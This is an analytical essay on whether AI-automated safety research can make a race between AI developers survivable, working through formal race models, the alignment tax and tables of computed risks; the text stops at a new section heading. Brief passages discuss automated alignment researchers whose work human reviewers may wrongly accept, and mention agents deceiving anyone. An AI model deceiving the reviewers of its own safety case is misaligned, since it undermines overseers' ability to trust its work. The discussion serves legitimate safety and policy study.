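# Can cheap automated safety work make an AI race survivable?

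## The race argument, the alignment tax and the proposal to automate safety work

In an AI race, several companies or states each try to be the first to build AI systems far more capable than today's. Researchers have modelled such races mathematically since at least 2013, mostly because they worry that developers who would all prefer to be careful may give up safety to arrive first. A common reply is that AI systems will soon do safety research themselves, so cheaply that developers will give up little by being careful. Developers in a race give up staff, chips, product quality and time for safety. The reply is probably right about some of these, but cheaper staff won't help much if time decides who wins.

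### Why careful developers might cut corners

The race argument starts from four assumptions. Several developers are working on the same technology. Being first brings a large reward, such as a dominant market position or, for states, a military advantage. Safety work slows down whoever does it. And a disaster would harm everybody, including the developers who were careful.

A developer in this position, with a new model nearly ready, could spend another three months testing it. The testing lowers the chance of a disaster, which benefits the developer, its rivals and everyone else, but only the developer loses ground by waiting. So it tests for less time than all the developers would choose if they decided together. Economists call a cost that lands on others an externality. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the idea to AI labs, since each lab gains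 from arriving earlier and bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. The developer's rivals face the same calculation. Each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*).

The pressure applies to firms, laboratories and states, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). A race also shortens the time the world has to work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and pulls staff and money out of that work during the time that remains, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, also warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercial "race to the bottom" can worsen the risks of losing control of AI systems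 and of their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the argument into a formal model, in which developers might gradually reduce their precautions in response to one another until they reach a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each developer, from which no developer gains by changing only its own choice. The outcome may not be good for any of them, and they may all prefer another set of choices that none can bring about alone.

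Racing developers will not necessarily cut corners. A developer that causes a disaster loses along with everyone else, and Fudenberg and Koh recall Thomas Schelling's point that rivals with a shared interest in avoiding a bad outcome sometimes restrain one another. Liability, coordination and the commercial value of a reliable product can also change the result, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). The strength of the race argument therefore depends on how large the prize is, how much of the disaster each developer counts as its own loss, and how far a given amount of safety sets a developer back, which is the factor automation affects most directly.

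### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra burden of building a safe AI system rather than an unsafe one. The Alignment Forum's entry *Alignment Tax* includes developer time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. It describes two extremes. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI. The actual tax is presumably somewhere in between.

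In his conference talk *Current work in AI alignment*, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax* cites as the source of the distinction, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two responses to the tax. The first is for companies or governments to pay it and hold a system back until it is aligned, because somebody has persuaded them to or because they have agreed with their rivals to pay together. The second is for researchers to reduce it. They can advance algorithms that are easy to align, or make existing algorithms easier to align, until the remaining tax is small enough that developers will pay it anyway.

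*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz is more grudging, and says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't. Amodei's proposal to "pace the frontier" would also sacrifice time, because it means slowing the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up.

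Automated safety research belongs to the other response, since its purpose is to reduce the tax. How much it can do so depends on what the tax consists of. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, separates lost performance, development expense and delay before deployment in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post that was circulating by January 2023. His development expense includes both researchers' time and computing power. This section treats those two separately, making four parts in all, because a developer that replaces human researchers with AI agents spends less on people's time and more on computing power. Most of the examples below come from Leike's post and are old for the field, but they still illustrate each part.

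OpenAI's labor on InstructGPT, an early language model trained to follow instructions, included writing software for learning from human feedback, hiring and managing people to judge the model's answers, and assigning researchers to the project. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT's labor and computing together cost between 5 and 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size, so aligning a model ten times larger would have taken a similar effort.

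Computing power is a separate constraint because, as Gan points out, safety research, capability research and customers all use the same chips. Chips running experiments on how a lab's models deceive users cannot train its next model at the same time. In an illustrative scenario, Gan assumes that a lab at full speed puts 5 percent of its computing power into safety research and 50 percent into capability research.

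The performance tax is how much worse the finished product performs because it was aligned. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with conservative safeguards that blocked some legitimate uses, while Stable Diffusion and Midjourney came out with fewer safeguards and spread more widely. Leike calls this a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways. He suggests measuring lost performance by how much extra computing would be needed to recover it. If an aligned model must answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match its unaligned counterpart, the tax is 100 percent. The tax can also be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of similar size, because those models hadn't been trained to help them.

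Part of the alignment tax is time, because alignment work delays a model's release. To align GPT-3, OpenAI collected prompts and sample answers, trained the model on them, collected comparisons between answers, trained it again, and had people evaluate the result. The first pass took about nine months, and a later one took about three, with the software and data already in place. Leike did not expect the shorter delay to last, because more capable models would at some point need new alignment methods.

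The division matters because the four parts of the tax do not set a developer back equally in a race. The labor cost of safety is the part spent on research and engineering work. A developer's labor cost can differ greatly from the amount of ground it loses in the race to reach a given level of safety. A company might employ hundreds of safety researchers who work alongside the capability teams and delay nothing, so it spends a great deal on labor but loses hardly any ground. Another might wait six months for the results of a trial that two people are running. Nearly free labor would greatly reduce the first company's spending but do almost nothing for the second.

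### The case for automated safety researchers

Supporters of automation point out that technical AI safety employed only several hundred people worldwide in 2025, and that each new researcher takes years to train. Once one AI system does good research, its developer can run as many copies as its chips allow, around the clock and faster than a person thinks. The developer can then expand safety research by spending more on chips, without a decade of hiring.

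The plan also sets a lower bar than solving alignment outright. Under it, developers need only build a trustworthy AI researcher about as good as the best human ones, then have it work out how to align systems much smarter than people. OpenAI adopted this plan in 2023, when Leike and Ilya Sutskever set up its Superalignment team with a four-year deadline, according to the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

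Leike argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that people could trust the results because evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. People who could never have come up with an idea may still recognise it as a good one. If so, a small human staff can direct a very large automated one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the plan in steps. Developers first build agents that can do empirical alignment work. The agents then help to assemble a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe, for the next generation of agents. With each generation, AI systems take over more of the research. The paper objects that human reviewers may miss errors in the research and accept a safety case they should reject, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

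AI companies already use agents for research and engineering. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of approximately 30,000 agents working on these tasks at any one time in August 2026. OpenAI's research organisation says that by November it was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. These figures cover all research and engineering and do not separate out safety work. Some agents have done alignment work under test conditions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), they repaired one known fault in a model at a time.

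Leike also argues that an automated safety researcher can be inefficient because it doesn't compete for customers. If the automated alignment work for a new model would otherwise take 1 percent of the model's development cost, and keeping the automated researchers aligned makes them eleven times as expensive to run (a tax of 1,000 percent), the work takes 11 percent of the development cost. A developer might well accept that, whereas Leike thinks that even a 10 percent performance tax could be prohibitive for a product on the open market. The 11 percent figure assumes that the tax doesn't compound from one generation of models to the next.

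He makes no such allowance for time. If alignment falls behind capabilities, he writes, developers would have to slow down or pause, and that would be "a very difficult coordination problem". So one of the plan's best-known supporters sees delay as the part of the tax that remains harmful even when labor is abundant. There is already some evidence of the difficulty. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic found sessions of its model Claude spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for a person to respond.

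### What it would mean to survive the race

Arguments about automation often go wrong because people use "survivable" to mean different things. We can make the word precise using the hazard rate, which is the rate per unit of time at which a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet. In Gan's example, a hazard rate of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year. The probability of disaster in that year is about 11 percent, a little under 12, because the later months count only if the earlier ones passed safely.

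Cheap safety labor could then succeed in any of three senses, and it helps to give each a name.

- **The full-safety test.** Full safety becomes the equilibrium choice: when every rival takes all available precautions, no developer gains by taking fewer.
- **The risk test.** Developers may go on cutting corners, but the probability of disaster in the race falls by a worthwhile amount.
- **The gap test.** The gap closes between the risk under racing and the risk under a common agreement that binds every developer.

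The full-safety test is the most ambitious of the three, but passing it doesn't guarantee full safety. A game can have more than one equilibrium, so developers who could all sustain full safety might still settle on something worse. The risk test is what most people have in mind when they say that automation will help. The risk must be measured after developers have adjusted to cheaper safety work, since they may respond by going faster. How large a reduction counts as worthwhile is a judgment. A fall from 30 percent to 29 would save many lives in expectation, but few people would call the resulting race survivable.

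The gap test measures how much an agreement would still be worth. In Gan's version, every lab devotes the same share of computing power to capability research under the agreement, set at the level that is best for the labs jointly, without counting harm to everybody else. The comparison therefore measures how much danger the rivalry adds, and the agreement itself could still leave more risk than the public would accept. If the gap closes, reducing the alignment tax has achieved what an agreement to bear it together would have, but if the gap stays wide, the case for an agreement is as strong as before.

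A change can pass one test and fail another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of disaster is 60 percent under racing and 20 percent under an agreement, and that cheap AI labor lowers these to 45 and 2 percent. This passes the risk test, because a 15-point drop in the risk under racing is large. But the gap between racing and an agreement grows from 40 points to 43, because developers who have agreed to wait can give their automated researchers the months they need, and racing developers can't. The opposite can also happen. If AI labor let developers advance with far fewer chips, an agreement that rations chips would restrain them very little. The risk under it might rise from 20 percent to 55 while the risk under racing stayed at 60, which would nearly close the gap without making anyone safer. Full safety could also become the equilibrium choice when the best known precautions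 still leave a 50 percent chance of disaster.

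## Racing to the precipice: safety paid for with position in the race

Whether cheap safety labor passes any of these tests depends on what developers give up by being careful. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, careful developers give up only their position in the race. The model was released as a technical report in 2013 and published in a journal in 2016. It is short enough to work through in full, and several later race models extend it.

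### How the race works

A number of teams, n, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is how fast it could go with no precautions. Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

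Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.8, while its rival has a capability of 0.6 and chooses 0.3. Subtracting safety from capability gives scores of 0.1 and 0.3, so the weaker and less careful team wins, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. The stronger team's precautions don't reduce that risk, because it depends only on the winner's safety level.

A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

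The maximum capability μ determines how much skill matters compared with caution. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) interpret it as the average difficulty of developing the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. If μ is 10, capabilities differ by up to ten points and complete safety sets a team back by one, so it seldom changes who wins. If μ is 1, that one point equals the largest possible difference in capability between two teams.

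Because only the ranking of the scores matters, the teams would lose nothing as a group if they all chose complete safety. Every score would fall by one point, the most capable team would still win, and there would be no disaster. An agreement that binds every team therefore always brings the risk to zero in this model. The gap between racing and an agreement is then just the risk under racing, so the gap test and the risk test measure the same thing here.

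### What the teams know and what they choose

Armstrong and colleagues work out the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. They argued in 2013 that AI developers were close to this position, because developers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

All the teams then face the same decision. In a symmetric equilibrium they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its score rises by ε, so it overtakes any leader that was ahead by less than that, and its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each race that it wins in this way is worth s to it instead of (1 − e)s, a gain of es, so the expected gain is εes/μ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now less safe by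 ε, which costs it ε/n. The team has no reason to change its choice when the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if μ/(en) is 1 or more.

With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. Each team's expected payoff is 0.04, a one-in-five chance of winning multiplied by a one-in-five chance that the winner's AI is safe. If all five chose complete safety, each would expect 0.20. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by reducing safety.

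If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', strong teams are careful and weak ones gamble. A team with capability x wins only if its n − 1 rivals are all weaker, which happens with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. A strong team would win most of its races anyway, so it has many safe wins to spoil and few extra ones to gain. Balancing gains against losses as before leads to the condition es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. (It appears because a slightly stronger rival is also slightly more careful, and so easier to overtake.) The solution is a straight line,

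s = x/(1 + e(n − 1)),

up to a maximum of 1. In the five-team example, each team's safety is a fifth of its capability. The winner's capability averages 5/6, so its safety averages 1/6, and the risk of disaster is about 83 percent.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, use the missile race of the 1950s as an example of a state gambling because it thought it was behind. The United States believed the Soviet Union had a large lead in intercontinental missiles and hurried to catch up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example fits the model only loosely, because it shows a rushed build-up rather than skipped precautions.

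When every team's capability is public, only the two strongest teams matter. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning in that way is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays if es is greater than Δ. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to overtake, which gives

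s = Δ/e,

again up to a maximum of 1. Among five teams with μ = 1, the gap between the top two averages 1/6. With e = 1 the winner's safety also averages 1/6, and the risk is again about 83 percent.

### Lowering the price of safety

This model doesn't include wages, budgets or chips, so cheaper labor can change the outcome only by reducing how far safety sets a team back in the race. Hiring ten times as many safety researchers would not help a team unless they reduced the points it loses for being safe. Other race models include a cost of safety separate from the delay it causes.

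Staff and chips used for safety can still affect a developer's position indirectly, if the developer could have used them to go faster. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed and makes disaster more likely. Giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on the size of the market.

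In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each point of safety lowers a team's score by one point. An extension that is not in their paper lets this amount vary by making the score c − ks, where k is how much position a team gives up for each point of safety. Their model has k = 1. At k = 0.5, complete safety lowers the score by half a point.

Dividing every score by k gives c/k − s, which ranks the teams in the same order. This is the original game with capabilities between 0 and μ/k, so the original solution still applies. Halving k, the score a team loses per unit of safety, therefore has the same effect on risk as doubling μ. With r = μ/k, the risk of disaster is as follows.

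| What teams know | Risk at low r | Risk at high r |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 − r/(en) | 0, once r ≥ en |
| Own capability only | 1 − nr/[(n + 1)(1 + e(n − 1))] | [(1 + e(n − 1))/r]ⁿ/(n + 1), once r ≥ 1 + e(n − 1) |
| All capabilities | 1 − r/[e(n + 1)] | 1 − r/[e(n + 1)] + (r − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)rⁿ], once r ≥ e |

At k = 1 these are the original formulas. Armstrong and colleagues saw little that anyone could do about μ, because the technology largely determines how much skill matters. Their best suggestion was to direct research towards approaches in which a team gains little by taking risks. Automated safety labor could have the same effect if it lowers k, but how far it can lower k depends on which safety work still takes calendar time.

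These are the risks in the five-team example, with e = 1 and μ = 1.

| Race cost of safety, k | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 17% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

If safety set teams back half as far in the race as it originally did, the race would still end in disaster at least 60 percent of the time. If it set them back a fifth as far, the risk would depend heavily on what the teams know. Teams that know nothing choose complete safety, so the race passes the full-safety test, but teams that know everything still face a 39 percent risk of disaster.

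### Why close rivals stay dangerous

When capabilities are public, the danger comes from near-ties. At k = 0.1 and e = 1, a runner-up that abandons every precaution gains only 0.1 points on a fully careful leader. A leader with a larger capability advantage than that can be completely safe without being overtaken. In the five-team example, the leader has such an advantage in 59 percent of races.

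In the other 41 percent, the top two are within 0.1 of each other, and even a precaution that sets the leader back very little can lose it the race. A leader that is 0.02 ahead can raise its safety level only to 0.2 before it loses its lead, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. The risk averages a little over half across the close races, so the overall risk is still 22 percent when safety sets teams back a tenth as much.

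Teams that know only their own capability can't tell when a race is close. At k = 0.1, any team with capability above 0.5 chooses complete safety, so danger remains only if all five teams are below that level, which has about a 3 percent chance of happening.

The difference grows as k falls and safety sets a team back less in the race. To bring the risk down to 1 percent in the five-team example, k must fall to about 0.11 if teams know only their own capability. If they know everyone's, it must fall to about 0.004, because halving a small k then only halves the risk. So with public capabilities, the race fails the full-safety test whenever k is above zero, although it can pass the risk test comfortably.

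AI companies can test one another's released models, so today's AI race is probably closer to public information than to complete ignorance. This is a reason to give the last column of the table more weight than the first.

Reducing enmity also reduces the danger. When capabilities are public or unknown to everyone, the results depend on k and e only through their product, so halving enmity (e) does as much good as halving the ground a team loses in the race by adding safety (k). Bova and colleagues use this result to analyse a windfall clause, a commitment by every competitor to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI. The clause narrows the gap between winning and losing, because winner and loser both value some of what the donations achieve.

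In their model, if firms pledge a share τ of the profits and consider the donations a fraction d as bad as a disaster, enmity falls by a factor of (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). If the five firms pledge half their profits and d is 0.4, enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. With public capabilities and k = 0.2, this lowers the risk from 39 percent to about 27 percent without further progress on safety. But all the firms must sign and trust the winner to pay.

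### Luck, and precautions by the loser

The persistent danger from close rivals depends on the unrealistic assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to a race between two states. A higher score improves a state's odds of winning by an amount that depends on a parameter m, which they call decisiveness. At m = 10, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 73 percent of the time. As m grows without limit, their public-information results become those of Armstrong and colleagues.

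Luck changes what cheap safety can achieve. Consider two equally capable rivals who know that they are level, and add the race cost k to the model with luck (another extension, not a result from the paper). If one of them cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by εmk/4, and each extra win is worth es. It would have won half the time anyway, so the loss is ε/2. The gain equals the loss at

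s = 2/(emk),

up to a maximum of 1. Without luck, level rivals take no precautions at all, however small k is. With m = 10 and e = 1, they choose a safety level of 0.2 at k = 1 and complete safety at k = 0.2. At k = 0.1, both states choose complete safety whatever the gap in capability between them, because even a state that is far behind gains too little from cutting corners. So cheap safety can pass the full-safety test between rivals who see each other clearly, provided that luck plays a large enough part.

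Unfortunately, luck may matter less as the race goes on. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much extra effort would achieve. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast how long the remaining work would take. If AI follows the same course, decisiveness will rise towards the end. At m = 100 and e = 1, k would have to fall to 0.01 to guarantee complete safety at every gap in capability. The position a team loses by being safe could therefore be small enough early in the race but too large near the finish.

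Luck also weakens the original model's surprising result that knowing more about rivals tends to make the race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only in very decisive races. In their main simulation, the order reverses at m = 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. When capabilities are public, a state can see that it is too far behind to bother racing. In less decisive races, this benefit outweighs the danger from states discovering that they are close.

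The original model is also too optimistic because it counts only the winner's precautions, even though a losing team could cause a disaster with its own tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the outcome too. Each state then cares less about its own precautions, since they protect only part of what it stands to win. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, enmity is at its maximum, and the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, each state chooses half the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions counted (unless it was already choosing the maximum). To undo that, each unit of safety would have to set a state back half as far in the race.

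### When the last precautions cost the most

In the formula c − ks, each unit of safety also sets a team back by the same amount. Emery-Xu and colleagues use a linear tradeoff in their model too, and acknowledge that it is restrictive. This assumption matters a good deal for automation, because AI systems may make some safety work almost instant while other work takes as long as before.

Suppose the five teams again know nothing about capabilities, with e = 1 and μ = 1, but AI labor now provides the first 60 percent of safety without losing them any ground in the race. The remaining 40 percent sets them back as much as before. Each team then chooses a safety level of 0.6, because it considers how much ground it would lose by taking the next precaution, not the average across all precautions. The risk falls from 80 to 40 percent, which is a large gain, but further progress on automating the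 first 60 percent won't reduce it more, because that part already loses the teams no ground.

The teams would begin to choose more safety only when the difficult part set them back less than a third as much as it originally did. They would choose complete safety when it set them back a fifth as much, the same threshold as when every precaution sets them back equally. Whether they choose complete safety therefore depends on how far the last precaution sets them back. If that precaution is a long trial that nobody can hurry, the average reduction across all safety work is a poor guide to whether the race will be safe.

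### One choice, made once

Each team in the original model chooses its safety level once, without seeing what the others choose. Seeing how a rival behaves, which is different from knowing its capability, can make a race safer. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until they decide to stop for good. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone. At some point the extra profit from advancing no longer justifies the danger, even for a firm that expects its rival to stay where it is. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes further.

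This works because each firm sees at once when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that if firms learn this too slowly, racing until disaster strikes can also be an equilibrium. Stopping is the only precaution in their model, so the firms need quick and reliable news of each other's decisions, which cheaper safety research would not by itself provide.

In the laboratory, people also react to what their rivals do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people played a race in pairs over at least five rounds. A safe move took a player one step forward and an unsafe move one and a half. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, or when they had fallen behind. These patterns come from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance, and an unsafe move endangered only the player who made it.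 The speed advantage of unsafe moves never changed, so the experiment can't show whether people choose safety more often when it slows them down less.

The original model also holds capabilities fixed during the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn as they go. In each period a state can use the technology immediately or wait until it understands it better, and it can choose between a safer version and a more powerful one. In the original model with public capabilities, all the danger comes from near-ties, but here a close race is sometimes safer than one with a wider gap. When enmity is high, a capable state that has fallen somewhat behind may be able to win only by cutting corners, and catching up removes its reason to take that risk. Catching up makes the race more dangerous when enmity is moderate, or when the state is so far behind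 that it has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners.

Because capabilities are fixed in the original model, a team that loses less ground to safety also can't respond by building a more powerful and more dangerous system, so lowering k never increases the risk. The labor that lowers k doesn't speed up anyone's capability research in the model either, although in practice the same AI systems could probably do both kinds of work.

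## Evolutionary race models: the cost of safety and the delay it causes

In the one-shot model, safety sets a team back in the race but costs no money, so automation has no wage bill to cut. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which safety both costs careful developers money and slows them down, with a separate parameter for each. We can therefore set the monetary cost to zero, leave the speed parameter as it is, and see what changes.

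### A race with two costs

Developers compete in pairs. A careful developer moves at speed 1, needs W rounds to finish, and pays a labor cost c each round for its precautions. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a speed s greater than 1, so it finishes in W/s rounds. If W is 100 and s is 1.5, the careful developer needs 100 rounds and the unsafe one about 67. The difference s − 1 measures how much speed a developer gives up by being careful.

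The first developer to finish wins a prize B, and developers who finish together split it. In each round, developers also sell intermediate products, dividing a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. If a developer cuts corners on safety, there is a chance f in each round that customers find out and refuse its product, so it earns nothing that round. There is also a chance p that a disaster wipes out everything it has earned. A developer that cuts corners half the time has half that risk of disaster. In the basic version of the model, the disaster harms nobody else.

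A developer's income from one round, before the prize, is as follows.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | b/2 − c | (1 − f)b/(s + 1) + fb − c |
| Unsafe | (1 − f)sb/(s + 1) | (1 − f²)b/2 |

Han and colleagues usually set b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. If customers never find out that a developer is unsafe, a safe developer earns 1 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. Cutting corners always earns more in the current round, so the risk of disaster is the only reason not to do it.

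### How a strategy spreads

Developers in this model don't calculate their best move. They copy whoever seems to be doing well, which is why the model counts as evolutionary. In a population of 100, a developer now and then compares its average earnings with another's and adopts the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is how much more the other earns and β is how strongly developers respond to the difference. At β = 0.1, a developer copies one that earns 10 more about 73 percent of the time. Very occasionally, a developer tries a strategy at random.

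A developer's strategy can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means it starts safe and then copies what its rival did in the previous round.

Han and colleagues use risk dominance to find out which strategy wins in the long run. A strategy is risk-dominant over another if a single newcomer using it is more likely to take over a population that uses the other than the reverse. In a large population, the risk-dominant strategy is the one that earns a developer more on average when the developer is equally likely to meet either strategy.

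### The three regions

In a short race, the prize per round is far larger than the income per round. Han and colleagues use a prize B of 10,000 over W = 100 rounds, or 100 per round, and a market worth 4 per round. Income and the cost c therefore have little effect on the payoffs. Two careful developers finish together and share the prize, so each averages B/(2W) per round. The average payoffs below are in units of that amount.

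| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | 2s(1 − p) | s(1 − p) |

When an unsafe developer competes with a careful one, it wins the whole prize instead of half, reaches it s times as fast, and keeps it with probability 1 − p, while the careful developer gets nothing.

Both boundaries follow from this table. Developers earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe when 1 is greater than s(1 − p), which means

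p > 1 − 1/s.

For risk dominance, we add up each row. Safety wins when 1 + 0 is greater than 2s(1 − p) + s(1 − p), which means

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

When the risk is above the second boundary, safety spreads. Below the first, cutting corners spreads, and developers earn more that way. Between the two, developers end up cutting corners although all of them would earn more if none did. At s = 1.5, this middle region runs from a risk of 0.33 to 0.78. In the simulation with a risk of 0.6, unsafe developers take over, as predicted.

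These comparisons count only what developers earn. At s = 2, the formula implies that they earn more as a group by cutting corners whenever the risk of disaster is below 50 percent. That may be reasonable if the disaster is a failed product that ruins its maker, but the first boundary is much too high if the disaster would also kill bystanders.

Risk dominance is also a stricter standard than the full-safety test. If all the others are safe, a developer gains by cutting corners when 2s(1 − p) > 1, so full safety is an equilibrium once the risk p reaches 1 − 1/(2s), which is 0.67 at s = 1.5. Between 0.67 and 0.78, no developer in an all-safe population would have reason to change, but a population that copies success would still drift towards cutting corners.

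Conditional safety does not help in a short race. By the time a conditionally safe developer reacts, its rival is already ahead, and matching the rival's speed does not close the gap. Restraint has better prospects in continuous-time models. Gan says that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, high risk rules out perpetual racing.

### What free labor changes

Neither boundary depends on the cost c. If AI systems did all the safety work for free but took just as long, developers would still cut corners at the same levels of risk. A careful developer loses the prize because it finishes second, and cheaper safety work doesn't help it finish sooner.

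The boundaries are approximations for a very large prize and a short race. Han and colleagues find that c matters a good deal in a long race, where income along the way matters more than a distant prize. As a check on what the boundaries leave out, the table below shows what happens when c falls from 1 to 0. The figures come from putting s = 1.5, b = 4, B = 10,000 and f = 0 into the paper's full formulas, and are not in the paper.

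| Rounds to finish (W) | Risk above which all earn more if all are safe | Risk above which always being safe spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.78 → 0.77 |
| 2,500 | 0.40 → 0.20 | 0.73 → 0.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 → 0.00 | 0.64 → 0.18 |

In the short race, free labor moves each boundary by about a hundredth. In the longest race, it changes the result almost completely, because it doubles the income per round of a careful developer that meets another careful developer, from 1 to 2, and the developer has almost no prize to lose.

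As W grows without limit and f stays at zero, the first boundary becomes 2c/b and no longer depends on speed. Conditional safety does well in these races too, because a developer that has fallen slightly behind still gets its share of the market. It spreads against unsafe play once the risk is above c/b, or 0.25 with the usual numbers. Developers would earn more by cutting corners until the risk reaches the first boundary, 0.5, so between 0.25 and 0.5 their caution lowers their earnings. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in that range. If safety labor were free, c would be zero, both boundaries would fall to zero, and the conflict would disappear. If c is more than half of b, careful developers lose money in every round and no level of risk makes safety profitable.

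Detection follows the same pattern as labor. When customers catch an unsafe developer, it loses a round's income but can still win the prize, so detection has little effect in a short race. The short-race boundaries do not move even if the developer also loses its income for many later rounds. In a long race, frequent detection limits unsafe play to cases where the risk is low.

The effect of free labor therefore depends on how close developers think the prize is. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, wrote that AI able to do everything people do would probably take a very long time to develop, which would make the race for it a long one. A company that expects it within a few years is in a race much closer to the short one, where the saving on staff hardly matters.

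### Reducing the delay instead

Suppose that automation saves time, so that unsafe developers move only 10 percent faster than careful ones instead of twice as fast. In the short race, the thresholds change as follows. (This is again a calculation from the formulas above, not a result from the paper.)

| Risk above which | s = 2 | s = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All earn more if all are safe | 0.50 | 0.09 |
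| Full safety is an equilibrium | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Safety spreads by imitation | 0.83 | 0.70 |

Every threshold falls, so safety is easier to sustain. But the first threshold falls much further than the last, which widens the middle region from 33 percentage points to 61. The region's width is 2/(3s), so it grows as s shrinks.

Whether this improvement in safety technology helps depends on the risk of cutting corners. If the risk is 75 percent, the population switches from unsafe to safe play, which is a very large gain. If the risk is 30 percent, developers cut corners both before and after the improvement, so nobody is any safer, but an agreement becomes more valuable. At s = 2, developers who negotiated in their joint interest would have agreed to cut corners, because doubling their speed was worth a 30 percent chance of losing everything. At s = 1.1, they would agree to be safe. The gap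 in risk between racing and an agreement grows from zero to 30 percentage points, so the improvement fails the gap test.

The lower boundary falls so far partly because the model averages payoffs per round, so a developer that gets the same prize in half the time does twice as well. If developers cared only about the size of the prize, all of them would do better under full safety at any level of risk, and safety would spread only above a risk of two thirds, whatever the value of s. Shortening the delay would then have no effect unless it were eliminated.

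### Does a small lead win everything?

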